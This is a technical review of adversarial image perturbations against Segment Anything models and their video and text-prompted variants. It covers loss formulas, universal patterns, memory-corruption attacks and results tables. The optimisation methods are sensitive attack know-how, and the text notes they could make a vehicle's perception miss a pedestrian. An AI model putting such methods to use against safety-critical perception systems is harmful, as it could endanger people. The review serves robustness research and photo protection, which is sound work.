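maximise ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖₂², subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ(x) is the embedding, the grid of features that the encoder computes for image x. The attacker subtracts the clean embedding from the altered one, squares each difference and adds up the squares. Computing this sum requires the encoder's weights and the image, but no click, box or target mask.

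The attack works because SAM reuses the same embedding for every prompt. Clicking again after a bad mask can't recover information that the perturbation has destroyed.

The distance is at its minimum, zero, on the unaltered image, so the gradient there is also zero. The attacker has to start from a small random perturbation, or the first step will leave the image unchanged.

However, a large distance doesn't guarantee a wrong mask. The formula measures the size of a change regardless of how much the decoder uses the changed features, so an attack could in principle move the embedding a long way with little effect on any mask. Croce and Hein rely on the intuition that a sufficiently distorted embedding is no longer useful for precise segmentation, and they test it experimentally.

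The click experiment used 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset with detailed human annotations, with one click placed well inside each of 589 objects or regions. The attack ran 100 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size against SAM's largest encoder. The scores measure overlap with the human annotations, so even the unattacked model scores well below 100%.

| Budget | mIoU with one click |
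|---|---|
| No attack | 59.9% |
| 1/255 | 16.7% |
| 2/255 | 11.6% |
| 4/255 | 9.4% |
| 8/255 | 7.3% |

Most of the damage occurs at the smallest budget. However, a universal version of the attack, which adds the same pattern to every image, was nearly harmless at 1/255, where mIoU was 59.0%. At 8/255, it lowered mIoU to 11.2% on images that Croce and Hein had not used to compute the pattern.

They also tried several clicks at once, which is closer to how people use SAM. In pictures of a few objects, they gave the model up to four points on the object and four on areas to leave out. The extra clicks generally didn't restore the mask, especially at 8/255, but without scores it is hard to tell how often a user who kept clicking would eventually succeed.

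The evidence for box prompts is also visual. At perturbation budgets between 1/255 and 8/255, SAM often returned an almost empty mask, or a mask of everything in the box except the object. Sometimes the mask extended beyond the box. The attack damaged the masks of small and medium-sized objects most. It was less effective when the box covered the whole image. SAM normally segments the background for such a box, and under attack it still returned part of the correct mask.

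In segment-everything mode, SAM places its own grid of clicks on the image and merges the results. Some large, evenly coloured areas kept their masks at a budget of 1/255 but lost them as the budget grew. These areas resemble the backgrounds that survived with the whole-image box, which suggests that large, uniform regions are harder to erase than small objects.

Croce and Hein repeated the attack on SEEM, another promptable model, which also accepts text and audio and can label every region of an image with one of 133 categories. A budget of 1/255 changed many of the labels, although some original shapes remained recognisable until the budget increased. The same altered images also spoiled the masks SEEM produced when prompted with several object names. Like SAM's, SEEM's image encoder runs without the prompt, which is the only design similarity that matters for this attack. These results,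 too, are example pictures.

### When the model encodes the image again

The attack depends on every prompt using the same embedding, which isn't always the case. SAM's segment-everything mode has an optional setting that cuts the image into overlapping pieces, encodes each separately and combines the masks. This takes more computation but can find finer detail.

With this setting, SAM recovered several objects in some of the attacked images, especially small ones. Croce and Hein think this is because all the pixels of the perturbation jointly distort the embedding. A crop contains only part of the perturbation, and that part may be too weak on its own. The crop also reaches the encoder at a different scale, which may weaken the perturbation further.

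They adapted the attack by computing most of its steps on random crops. At each step, with 80% probability, they picked a rectangle between 30% and 90% of the image's width and height and updated only the pixels inside it. The resulting perturbation did more damage than the original attack in the multi-crop setting and slightly less in the normal one. In both settings, SAM tended to produce many tiny masks.

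This weakness could matter outside segment-everything mode, the only setting Croce and Hein tested. People often crop photographs, and cropping one before clicking on it also makes SAM compute a new embedding. An attacker who wants to protect a published image would therefore be wise to include crops in the optimisation.

### Computing cost and control over the mask

For SAM, a many-prompt attack takes only somewhat more computation than an encoder attack. The attacker runs the encoder once per step, whatever the number of prompts, and then runs the decoder once for each prompt. The gradients from all the prompts add up at the embedding, so one backward pass through the encoder is enough. A hundred decoder runs take less computation than one encoder run, so using a hundred points would at most roughly double the computation per step. The channel selection used by Long and colleagues adds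 about 512 decoder runs before the attack starts, which together take at most about as much computation as five encoder runs.

Computing a separate perturbation for each prompt would be slow and wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker can publish only one version of the image. A more serious limitation of the many-prompt approach is that a grid can cover the clicks in one rectangle, but not the practically endless combinations of clicks and boxes over a whole photograph.

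S-RA also gives the attacker more control over the result than the embedding attack does. With S-RA, the attacker tries to push every logit below zero for any click in the rectangle. The embedding attack is designed only to change the features, so the attacker can't choose whether the mask comes back empty, inverted or scattered across the image. That may not matter to someone who wants to keep others from cutting a figure out of a photograph, but it probably matters to someone who wants a vehicle's perception system to miss a single pedestrian. A scene full of broken masks is much easier to notice than one missing person.

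The attacker can regain some control by altering the image so that its embedding approaches a chosen target, such as the embedding of another picture. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023) compared this with optimising over many clicks. The goal was to make SAM return the masks it would produce for the other picture, so a higher mIoU means a stronger attack. Optimising over 100 clicks gave an mIoU of 57.6% on those clicks and 47.0% on 64 others. Matching the embedding gave 75.7%.

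Zheng and colleagues found that the score on the training clicks fell as they added more clicks, which they attribute to conflicts between the prompts. That makes sense for their goal, because each click requires a different mask. Conflicts are probably milder when the attacker only wants to remove masks, because every click then has the same target, an empty mask. Their result is therefore good evidence for copying an embedding to impose masks, but weaker evidence about removing them.

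Zhou and colleagues' comparison of attacks on SAM 3 has no clear winner. They turned several earlier attacks into universal ones, using the same optimisation settings for each, and tested them with click, box and text prompts. On single images, S-RA was stronger, leaving an average mIoU of 23.0%, compared with 27.2% for Lu and colleagues' method, which targets the encoder's features. On video, the feature attack was stronger, leaving 32.3%, compared with 40.0% for S-RA. Neither attack was designed for SAM 3 or for use as a fixed pattern, so these averages may not reflect how the methods compare on the models they were built for.

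### Why boxes are harder to defeat

A tight box contains much more information than a click. It fixes the object's position and size, so the model only has to work out the outline. An ellipse covers about 79% of the smallest box around it, so a mask that filled the box would have that IoU with an elliptical object even if the features contained nothing useful. To defeat the box, the perturbation has to make the decoder leave out pixels that the box alone would suggest including. This may also help explain why the whole-image box held up, since the background often takes up most of the image.

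Zhou and colleagues write that attacks on features work less well when the prompt contains a lot of information, and their tests on SAM 3 fit that claim. The table shows mIoU against annotated masks on three video datasets. Each attack uses one fixed pattern with a budget of 10/255.

| Attack | YouTube: click | YouTube: box | MOSE: click | MOSE: box | DAVIS: click | DAVIS: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
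| None | 85.3% | 88.3% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| S-RA | 32.2% | 51.2% | 34.4% | 44.2% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | 25.8% | 50.3% | 24.1% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 53.2% |

Under attack, SAM 3 keeps a higher mIoU with box prompts than with clicks in all six comparisons. Part of this gap exists without any attack, because SAM 3 is already more accurate with boxes, but each attack also lowers the click scores by more points. On the YouTube videos, for instance, the feature attack lowered mIoU by 60 points for clicks and 38 for boxes. On MOSE the drops were much closer, at 45 and 42 points.

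The feature attack and the attack that Zhou and colleagues developed themselves are also weaker against boxes than against clicks, so S-RA's weakness against boxes may not simply reflect its origin in work on clicks alone. Zhou and colleagues included boxes in the optimisation and, in one part of the loss, gave them five times the weight of clicks. On single images from the same three datasets, their attack still left an mIoU of 4% to 8% for boxes but less than 1% for clicks.

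Qiao and colleagues had found the opposite on the original SAM, where boxes were easier to defeat than clicks in almost every test. They computed each perturbation for a single image and the exact prompt they then tested, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a fixed pattern on images and boxes that were new to the attack. A box may therefore be easy to defeat when the attacker has it in advance and much harder when the user draws it later. The different models and kinds of perturbation could also explain some of the disagreement.

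## Can one perturbation work on every image and video frame?

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for all images. Unlike most of the attacks described so far, it doesn't require the photograph in advance, and the attacker doesn't have to run a hundred steps through a large image encoder for every frame of a live video.

Patterns of this kind can destroy nearly all of SAM's masks at a budget of 10/255. They work less well on SAM 2, partly because its memory of earlier frames can recover a lost object. But that memory can also preserve an error once the model has stored it.

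### One pattern for many images

The attacker looks for a single pattern r that does well on average:

minimise over r: average over images x and prompts P of L(x + r, P), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

L is a loss that falls as the mask gets worse, as in the attacks on a single image. The attacker collects the images as a training set, and the test uses other images. At each step, the attacker adds the current pattern to a few training images, computes a gradient for each, sums them and takes a PGD step.

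In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein use the same embedding distance as for single images. They draw 10 images at a time from a set of 100 and scale each image's gradient to the same length so that no image dominates the step. Their main universal attack takes 500 steps, or 5,000 gradients. Attacking 50 images separately with 100 steps each takes as much computation, but the universal attack produces a perturbation that the attacker can then add to any number of images.

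The shared pattern is weaker than image-specific perturbations at the same budget. At 2/255, it left SAM with an mIoU of 45.1% on new images, compared with 11.6% for perturbations computed separately for each image. At 4/255, it still left 20.1%, more than the image-specific attack left at 1/255. This is probably because gradients from different images often have opposite signs at the same pixel, so they partly cancel.

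### Making the encoder respond to the pattern

An attack that works well on one image can fail when the attacker trains it on many. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, converted the Attack-SAM method into a universal attack by switching to a different training image at every step. With a perturbation limit of 10/255, SAM's masks for 100 new images still had an mIoU of 59.5% with its masks for the clean versions, compared with 87.0% under random noise of the same size. When the researchers used the same image at every step, the attack reduced the mIoU on that image to zero.

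Han and colleagues suspect that the optimisation fails because its target changes with every image. They therefore stopped comparing masks and instead sought a pattern for which the encoder produces nearly the same features whether it receives the pattern alone or added to a photograph.

They use contrastive learning, a training method that makes the features of chosen pairs similar and those of other pairs different. Let q be the features of the pattern alone, k₊ the features of the pattern added to a photograph, and kᵢ the features of ordinary photographs. The loss is:

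L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / ( exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ) ]

The feature vectors all have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The temperature τ, set to 0.1, magnifies the differences between these similarities. The loss falls as the pattern's features change less when a photograph is added to it, and as they become less similar to the features of ordinary photographs.

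This pattern left an mIoU of 15.0% for randomly chosen clicks. The photographs were essential to this result, as the mIoU was 85.1% when Han and colleagues instead paired the pattern with a cropped copy of itself, and 61.6% with a colour-shifted copy. The mIoU also fell as they added ordinary photographs to the denominator, from 38.9% with one to 15.0% with a hundred.

They then measured how similar the encoder's features were for different inputs.

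| Inputs compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Pattern alone, and pattern added to a photograph | 0.87 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.55 |
| One photograph with and without the pattern | 0.40 |
| Pattern alone, and a photograph | 0.34 |

The encoder's representation of an attacked photograph is much closer to that of the pattern alone than to that of the original photograph. Even two unrelated photographs have more similar representations than a photograph and its attacked version. Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern adds strong features of its own rather than exploiting weak spots in each image.

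Their explanation for the simpler attack's failure is less convincing. Croce and Hein also change the training images at every step and compare each altered image with its clean version, yet their pattern worked well at 8/255. A changing target alone evidently doesn't make a universal attack fail. Croce and Hein's attack may have succeeded because it used several images per step and targeted features instead of masks.

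Han and colleagues optimise their pattern through the encoder alone, so it doesn't depend on a prompt. In their examples, masks shrink when the user clicks but spread when the user draws a box. They suggest that the pattern makes the logits inside and outside the object more alike, but say they have no clear explanation. The 15.0% figure applies only to clicks.

### DarkSAM: swapping object and background

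*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) returns to attacking the mask, but with a broader target. For each training image, it merges the masks from 10 random prompts into one region that covers the main objects. The attack then pushes logits inside this region towards −1 and logits outside it towards +1.

A second part of the loss targets texture. It uses a wavelet transform to separate an image into coarse shapes and fine detail, then rewards changes to the detail and penalises changes to the shapes. Zhou and colleagues added it because earlier work had suggested that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. They report that it helps the pattern work on images from other datasets.

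They computed each pattern on 100 images with a budget of 10/255 and tested it on 2,000 others, using the smallest of SAM's three encoders. The table shows mIoU against annotated masks when the training and test images come from the same dataset and use the same type of prompt.

| Dataset | Click: clean | Click: attacked | Box: clean | Box: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.4% | 0.4% | 74.6% | 4.9% |
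| COCO | 62.8% | 1.2% | 79.0% | 3.0% |
| Cityscapes | 50.7% | 0.1% | 64.6% | 0.3% |
| SA-1B | 77.2% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 5.2% |

The pattern was weaker on kinds of images that weren't used to compute it. When a pattern computed on Cityscapes street scenes was applied to COCO's everyday photographs, mIoU was 22.2% for clicks and 26.4% for boxes.

Zhou and colleagues call the attack prompt-free because it doesn't require the user's prompt, but its effectiveness still depends heavily on the type of prompt used in training. On COCO, a pattern computed with clicks lowered the mIoU for boxes by 25.3 points, to about 54%, while one computed with boxes lowered it to 3.0%. The pattern computed with boxes lost no effectiveness against clicks, lowering their mIoU to about 1%. Long and colleagues likewise found that attacks computed for a box defeat both prompt types more often than attacks computed for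 a click.

DarkSAM far outperformed five older attacks that Zhou and colleagues converted to universal ones, none of which lowered mIoU by more than 13.2 points. However, they didn't test the encoder attack by Croce and Hein or the contrastive method, both of which they cite as concurrent work. Han and colleagues measured overlap with the masks SAM produced for clean images, while Zhou and colleagues measured overlap with annotations, so we can't tell from their scores which design is better.

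### Why these patterns weaken on SAM 2

Mostly the same team then tested DarkSAM on SAM 2 in *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They used videos from the YouTube-VOS and MOSE datasets and again a budget of 10/255. The attack lowered SAM's mIoU by 98% of its clean value, but SAM 2's by only 22%.

They attribute this to two kinds of information that SAM 2 stores. The model reuses the prompt from the first frame, which keeps directing it towards the object. Its memory bank also holds features from several recent frames, so if one frame is damaged, the model can still locate the object from the others.

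To test the role of memory, Zhou and colleagues added adversarial noise to a single frame in the middle of a video. SAM 2's mask on that frame hardly got worse. When they disturbed the stored features of earlier frames instead, the current mask became noticeably worse. They also computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to all later frames. This didn't degrade the masks much, even with a budget of 32/255.

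Memory can't be the whole explanation, because DarkSAM is also weak when SAM 2 segments separate frames. In the same paper, SAM 2 under DarkSAM's attack still had an mIoU of 64.4% on individual YouTube frames and 67.5% on YouTube videos. The scores are close even though SAM 2 presumably has no earlier frames to draw on when it segments individual frames. Zhou and colleagues mention that SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data may have made it more robust, and the single-frame scores support that.

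### UAP-SAM2

Zhou and colleagues designed a universal attack for SAM 2, which they call UAP-SAM2. It begins with target scanning. The attacker divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the pattern doesn't depend on where the user clicks. The loss then adds up three terms:

- Semantic confusion pushes the object's logits towards the background, using cross-entropy.
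- Feature shift moves the encoder's features for the attacked frame away from those of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos.
- Memory misalignment lowers the cosine similarity between the features of consecutive attacked frames, so that the stored frames are a poor guide to the next one. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would do the opposite if the attacker minimises the total, but the description is clear.)

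Zhou and colleagues say that the confusion term concentrates on pixels near the threshold, but ordinary cross-entropy has a larger gradient at confident object pixels. For a pixel that the attacker wants out of the mask, the derivative is 0.5 at a logit of 0 and almost 1 at a logit of 8.

Memory misalignment is also hard to achieve with a universal pattern, because consecutive frames are usually almost identical and the attacker adds the same pattern to each. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report that the current frame becomes less and less similar to earlier ones as the video goes on, which they call an avalanche effect.

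The tests used the smallest version of SAM 2, which averages above 76% mIoU without an attack. The video tests used 15 consecutive frames from each of 100 videos. The table shows mIoU at 10/255 for patterns computed and tested with clicks. The second-to-last row shows the lowest score in each column among seven earlier attacks, three of which the table doesn't list separately.

| Attack | YouTube: video | DAVIS: video | MOSE: video | YouTube: frames | DAVIS: frames | MOSE: frames |
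|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 64.4% | 62.3% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 55.5% | 63.9% |
| S-RA | 61.2% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 63.5% | 51.0% | 54.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.5% | 56.1% | 51.8% | 61.9% |
| DarkSAM | 67.5% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 64.4% | 53.0% | 64.4% |
| Best of seven | 42.6% | 52.3% | 50.8% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 53.5% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.0% | 42.5% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 50.1% |

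UAP-SAM2 is the strongest attack in every column, but it leaves much more of the mask intact than DarkSAM did on SAM. On video, it beats the best earlier attack by 10 points on DAVIS and 17 on MOSE. On separate frames, its lead on both datasets is less than 4 points, which suggests that attacking the connection between frames helps. On YouTube, however, its lead is smaller on video (6 points) than on separate frames (23 points).

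Zhou and colleagues also computed patterns with boxes but again tested them with clicks, so the resulting scores, between 45% and 49% on video, don't measure how well the attack works when a user draws a box. Other teams have obtained quite different scores for UAP-SAM2 on other models and with other metrics.

### What an empty mask leaves in memory

A tracker can lose the object on the first frame and find it again later. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, attribute this to the model's memory. SAM 2 and similar trackers combine the image features with the mask values from before thresholding, not the finished mask, and keep the first frame's result in memory for the whole video.

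A pixel with a logit of −1 is outside the mask, but it still has a 27% probability of belonging to the object. At a logit of −8, the probability is about 0.03%. If an attack lowers the object's logits to −1 while the true background stays at −8, the mask is empty but the object's outline remains visible in the stored logits. DarkSAM sets its target logit to −1. DarkSAM found that the choice of target made little difference on still images. The choice could still matter on video.

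Shen, Liu and Ding therefore attack the memory directly. They move the stored first-frame features towards those that an empty mask would produce. In later frames, they take the features that the model has combined with its memory and make them as uniform as possible across the image, so that no location stands out as the object.

They compared this universal attack with UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3, whose tracker follows SAM 2's design, after recomputing both patterns for that model at 10/255. The scores are J&F, the average of mask IoU and the accuracy of the mask's contour. When the user supplied an accurate mask on the first frame of a DAVIS video, the score without an attack was 92.2. UAP-SAM2 lowered it to 55.4 and the new attack to 8.4. When the user supplied a click instead, the score fell from 72.1 to 23.9 under UAP-SAM2 and to 7.1 under the new attack.

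The prompt also affected how long the damage lasted. Shen, Liu and Ding took the frames that the model tracked successfully without an attack and measured the share on which an attack at least halved the score. For UAP-SAM2, the share was 85% with a click and 36% with a mask. An accurate mask puts a good description of the object into memory, which can help the tracker withstand the pattern or recover from it. A click gives the model less to store, and if the first mask is wrong, the memory carries the error into later frames. The attack on memory reached 90% with a click and 89% with a mask.

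### Drawing the tracker to another object

The attacks above are mostly meant to make the object disappear, but in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) try to make SAM 2 follow something else. They noticed that when the model becomes less confident, its alternative masks differ more from one another and the mask decoder's attention moves away from the object. These changes indicate which other parts of the scene the model might mistake for the target.

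DistractAttack runs SAM 2 on the clean and the attacked video in parallel. It collects three kinds of candidate distractor: regions whose features resemble the target's, regions in masks that the decoder proposed but didn't choose, and regions that attract attention in the attacked run. It stores features of up to ten recurring distractors and merges very similar ones. The loss then pushes the perturbation to remove the mask from the target, produce a mask on the most strongly supported distractors, and make the target's features resemble theirs.

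In DistractAttack's video setting, the attacker computes one pattern per video and adds it to every frame. In its one-shot setting, the attacker changes only the first frame. DistractAttack therefore isn't universal in the same sense as UAP-SAM2. Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted UAP-SAM2 to both settings, so their comparison doesn't test whether a pattern works on unseen videos.

Their main metric, Q, compares bounding boxes instead of masks. They draw the tightest box around each predicted mask, compute its IoU with the annotated box, and average over frames and then over videos. A frame scores 1 if the object is absent and the model returns an empty mask, and 0 if only one of the two boxes is empty. A lower Q means a stronger attack. They also report how often the model outlined something entirely outside the target's box, and how often it returned an empty mask although the target was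 visible.

The table gives their results for the largest version of SAM 2.1, an updated SAM 2, on 104 videos of 100 frames each. The budget was 8/255 when the attacker changed all frames and 4/255 when the attacker changed only the first frame.

| Attack | Frames changed | Q | Wrong place | Empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| UAP-SAM2 | All | 0.689 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
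| DistractAttack | All | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| UAP-SAM2 | First | 0.245 | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| DistractAttack | First | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |

DistractAttack makes the tracker drift to the wrong place far more often than UAP-SAM2 does. Even so, the target disappears more often than the tracker drifts, and a misplaced mask may not be on the distractor that the attack promoted. The amount of drift also depends on the videos. When the attacker changed every frame, the tracker drifted in 18.4% of frames in an underwater dataset chosen for its many distractors, but in 4.5% of frames in the more general GOT-10k.

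The distractors still contribute to the attack. With only the loss that removes the mask, Q was 0.631 and the mask was in the wrong place on 2.8% of frames. Promoting all candidate regions equally barely changed that share (2.5%), but favouring the recurring ones raised it to 10.8%. A tracker that follows one object is probably easier to redirect to one consistent alternative than to several.

Changing only the first frame, at half the budget, did much more damage than changing every frame. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou and colleagues found that attacks on the first frame fail, but they tested DarkSAM, which Gebremedhin and colleagues also found weak in the one-shot setting, with a Q of 0.803. The stronger attacks corrupt what the model stores at the start, and the clean frames that follow don't repair it. The attacker can also fit the perturbation to one known frame instead of making it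 work on a hundred.

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts by computing patterns on the first 100 frames of ten videos and applying them unchanged at frames 400, 700 and 1,000. Q rose by 28.7% under DistractAttack and by 46.1% under UAP-SAM2, so tracking recovered less under DistractAttack. These percentages can't be increases over the averages in the table, because raising 0.689 by 46.1% would put Q above its maximum of 1. The comparison is weak evidence that DistractAttack's effect lasts longer, because it covers only ten videos and the starting points differ.

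The patterns also work on other researchers' trackers built from SAM 2. Gebremedhin and colleagues computed perturbations on one of five trackers (SAM 2.1, DAM4SAM, SAMURAI, SAMITE and SAM2Long) and tested them on the other four. Q was between 0.447 and 0.642 when they changed all frames, and between 0.076 and 0.192 when they changed only the first frame. The trackers manage memory or motion differently, and DAM4SAM's memory is designed to handle distractors. However, all five use the same SAM 2.1 weights, so the attacker already had the image encoder of every tested model.

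## What changes when the prompt is a sentence?

A click gives little more than a position, but people can describe the same object in many ways. One person might be "the man on the left", "tall guy in black" or "the one holding a plate", so an attacker who alters a photograph can't list every description in advance. Someone can also reword the sentence without changing the image.

Attacks on the image can make some models return an empty mask for most new phrases, although the best results use twice the usual perturbation budget. Rewording the prompt without altering the image has done less damage so far, and ordinary paraphrases cause some of that damage.

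### The image now affects the prompt too

When a user prompts with a click, altering the image does not change the prompt vector. In EVF-SAM it can, because the model computes the prompt vector from both the image and a phrase, such as "the man on the left". An attacker can therefore perturb the image to corrupt the features from SAM's image encoder, or to change the prompt vector so that it no longer matches the man the phrase describes.

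A sentence prompt gives the attacker an additional way to succeed, but a perturbation that works for one phrase may have little effect with another. In the supplement to *Unsegment Anything* (2024), Lu and colleagues computed separate attacks on a picture of a dog for a click on its body, a click on its paw, a box and the phrase "the black dog". Each attack produced different noise and had limited effect on the other prompts.

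Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a larger scale in *MBA*, also listed as *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher*. They attacked EVF-SAM, its SAM 2-based counterpart EVF-SAM2, and DMMI, a referring-expression model that doesn't contain SAM. They aimed to alter an image so that the model returns an empty mask for phrases the attacker never saw, which they call cross-text transfer.

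Their basic attack adds up the loss over K phrases:

minimise over r: Σₖ L( f(x + r, tₖ) ), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the image, r the perturbation and tₖ one of the phrases. For EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2, L is the clipped squared loss from Attack-SAM, which pushes every logit towards −10. For DMMI, L is cross-entropy with an all-background mask as the target. When K is 1, the method is an ordinary attack on one known prompt, and with more phrases it resembles the attacks that average over many clicks.

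### An opponent that changes the text

Chen and colleagues found that even a perturbation computed for several phrases can fit them too closely and fail on new ones. They therefore added a competing process that makes the phrases harder to attack during the optimisation.

The opponent can't use gradients to edit the words directly, because there is no small step from "left" to "tall". It works on the text embedding instead, the list of numbers into which the model converts a phrase. If Eₖ is the embedding of phrase k and dₖ the opponent's change to it, the optimisation becomes:

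min over r, max over d₁ … d_K: Σₖ L( f(x + r, Eₖ + dₖ) )

The budget is 16/255 for each pixel value and 0.2 for each number in an embedding. The attacker alternates between the two sides:

1. Keep the embeddings fixed and take PGD steps on the image that lower the loss, so that the masks shrink.
2. After every ten image steps, keep the image fixed and move each number in the embeddings by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, so that the object starts to return to the mask.
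3. Continue with the image, using the changed embeddings.

Suppose the altered image returns an empty mask for "the man on the left", but the highest logit is −0.5, just below the threshold of zero. A small change to the text embedding may raise the logits for part of the man above zero, so that he reappears in the mask. The attacker's next updates to the image then have to remove him for the changed embedding as well. This pushes his logits further below zero for the original phrase, and the extra margin may also keep the mask empty for "tall guy in black". The attacker discards the embedding changes at the end, and the user types an ordinary phrase.

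A changed embedding may not match anything a person could write, so it is only a rough substitute for a new phrase. The method has a precedent in *Mutual-Modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, which attacks CLIP's image input while defending through the text. The method also resembles adversarial training with the roles reversed, because the inner search helps the model recover the object and the outer search improves the attack.

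### Results on new phrases

Chen and colleagues used 750 images from each of three datasets. RefCOCO contains fairly short phrases, RefCOCO+ excludes absolute positions such as "on the right", and RefCOCOg contains longer descriptions. For each object in an image, they picked one phrase at random to compute the attack and kept the rest, about four per object, for testing.

They count an attack as successful if the mask's area is less than 30% of the annotated object's area. The table shows the success rates on RefCOCO at a budget of 16/255.

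| Attack | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 | DMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM (one click) | 5.4% | 0.8% | – |
| S-RA (grid of clicks) | 6.0% | 0.7% | – |
| One text | 36.6% | 16.0% | 43.1% |
| Several texts | 81.7% | 26.4% | 66.0% |
| Several texts with opponent | 84.1% | 34.6% | 71.0% |

This definition of success considers only mask size, so a small mask on the wrong person counts as a success and a full-sized mask on the wrong person counts as a failure. The overlap scores still support the main result. On EVF-SAM, the mIoU with the annotated masks was 40.2% after the one-text attack, 10.8% after the several-text attack and 9.9% with the opponent.

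A third metric in the paper measures the share of the image outside the mask by comparing that area with an all-background target. On EVF-SAM, this share was 89.0% for the unsuccessful Attack-SAM and 98.7% for the full method. Most of the image lies outside the object anyway, so even a very high score is weak evidence of a successful attack.

Attacks computed for clicks barely worked against phrases, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between clicks and language. However, they did not test an attack on the image encoder alone, such as Croce and Hein's, which needs no prompt. EVF-SAM's mask decoder relies on features from SAM's encoder, so an encoder attack might work against new phrases without using any text. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a successful attack on these models has to use text.

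### More objects or more wordings?

On EVF-SAM, using several texts instead of one raised the success rate by 45 points, and adding the opponent raised it by only 2 more. Chen and colleagues used one phrase per object, so the additional texts cover additional objects rather than describe the same object in different ways.

Suppose a photograph shows three people and the dataset has five phrases for each. The one-text attack uses one phrase about one person, and the several-text attack uses one phrase for each person. That leaves twelve phrases for testing, four for each person. If the one-text attack removed its target person for every wording and had no effect on the others, its success rate would be 4 out of 12, or 33%. The several-text attack could reach 100%.

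A low score for the one-text attack is therefore poor evidence that the attack depends on exact wording. The attack may work well for other descriptions of the same person and fail only when the user asks for someone else. Separate results for the object that the attack covered would distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report them. They also don't test an attack computed from several descriptions of one object.

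The several-text results are more informative about wording, because each test phrase describes an object that the attack already covered, but in words it did not use. On EVF-SAM, the success rate was 82%, so an attack computed with one description of an object usually works on other descriptions too. On EVF-SAM2, the rate was 26%. The attack may transfer poorly between wordings on that model, or it may fail even on the phrases used to compute it. The paper gives no success rate for those phrases.

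Chen and colleagues suggest that people could use such perturbations to protect personal photographs. The owner would need to think of every object that others might want to extract. The experiment doesn't test what happens when someone asks for an object the owner never described, such as a wristwatch or a badge.

### How much the opponent adds

Adding the opponent improved the attack on all three models and datasets. The gain over using several texts alone was about 2 points on EVF-SAM, 8 to 9 on EVF-SAM2 and 5 to 6 on DMMI.

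For the two SAM-based models, Chen and colleagues compared three places where an attacker can make changes: the text embedding that enters the multimodal encoder, both the text and image inputs to that encoder, and the finished prompt vector that goes to SAM. The table compares the success rates on RefCOCO.

| What the opponent changes | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (several texts alone) | 81.7% | 26.4% |
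| Text embedding | 80.6% | 27.1% |
| Text and image inputs | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Prompt vector | 84.1% | 31.4% |

Changing only the text embedding made the attack slightly weaker on EVF-SAM and less than a point stronger on EVF-SAM2. The main results instead come from changing the prompt vector for EVF-SAM and the combined inputs for EVF-SAM2. Simulating different words in the text therefore doesn't explain the gains on these models. More likely, the perturbation becomes less sensitive to changes in the vector that SAM finally receives, whatever their cause.

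The opponent can also be too strong. When it acted after every image step, the success rate on EVF-SAM was 78.6%, lower than without an opponent. When it acted every ten steps, the rate was 84.0%. Increasing its step size from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the rate to 79.2%.

The best settings in two of these comparisons score exactly the same as the main results, which suggests that Chen and colleagues chose those settings using the test phrases. Choosing them that way could account for much of a 2-point gain. The gains on EVF-SAM2 and DMMI look more reliable, because every interval and step size tested gave a higher success rate than using several texts alone.

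Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to decide how many steps to use. The paper mentions ten iterations per image and a text update every ten steps. In the printed algorithm, the text update comes after the image update, so with only ten image steps the text would be updated once, too late to affect the image. The ten iterations may instead count text updates, which would mean about a hundred image steps.

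### Smaller budgets and the more resistant model

The attack is much weaker at budgets below 16/255. The table shows success rates at four budgets. The paper doesn't name the model or dataset for this comparison, but the full method's scores at 16/255 match those for DMMI on RefCOCOg.

| Budget | One text | Several texts | Several texts with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.0% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
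| 8/255 | 15.2% | 27.6% | 30.6% |
| 12/255 | 23.4% | 44.9% | 48.4% |
| 16/255 | 26.0% | 57.1% | 63.5% |

At 8/255, the full method fails on more than two-thirds of the phrases by the area criterion. But the mIoU is 27.0%, so many of the remaining masks are badly wrong. This result is better for an attacker who only wants to make the output useless than for one who needs an empty mask.

EVF-SAM2 resisted every attack computed from text better than EVF-SAM did. Chen and colleagues credit SAM 2's memory, but they tested separate images, where the model should have no earlier frames to use. Differences in the image encoder or its training are a more plausible explanation, since DarkSAM was also much weaker on SAM 2 than on SAM when the models segmented individual frames. Memory matters more when a model follows a described object through a video. *See No Evil*, by Bouzidi and Al Faruque, reports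 attacks that cause lasting errors in the memory of such trackers.

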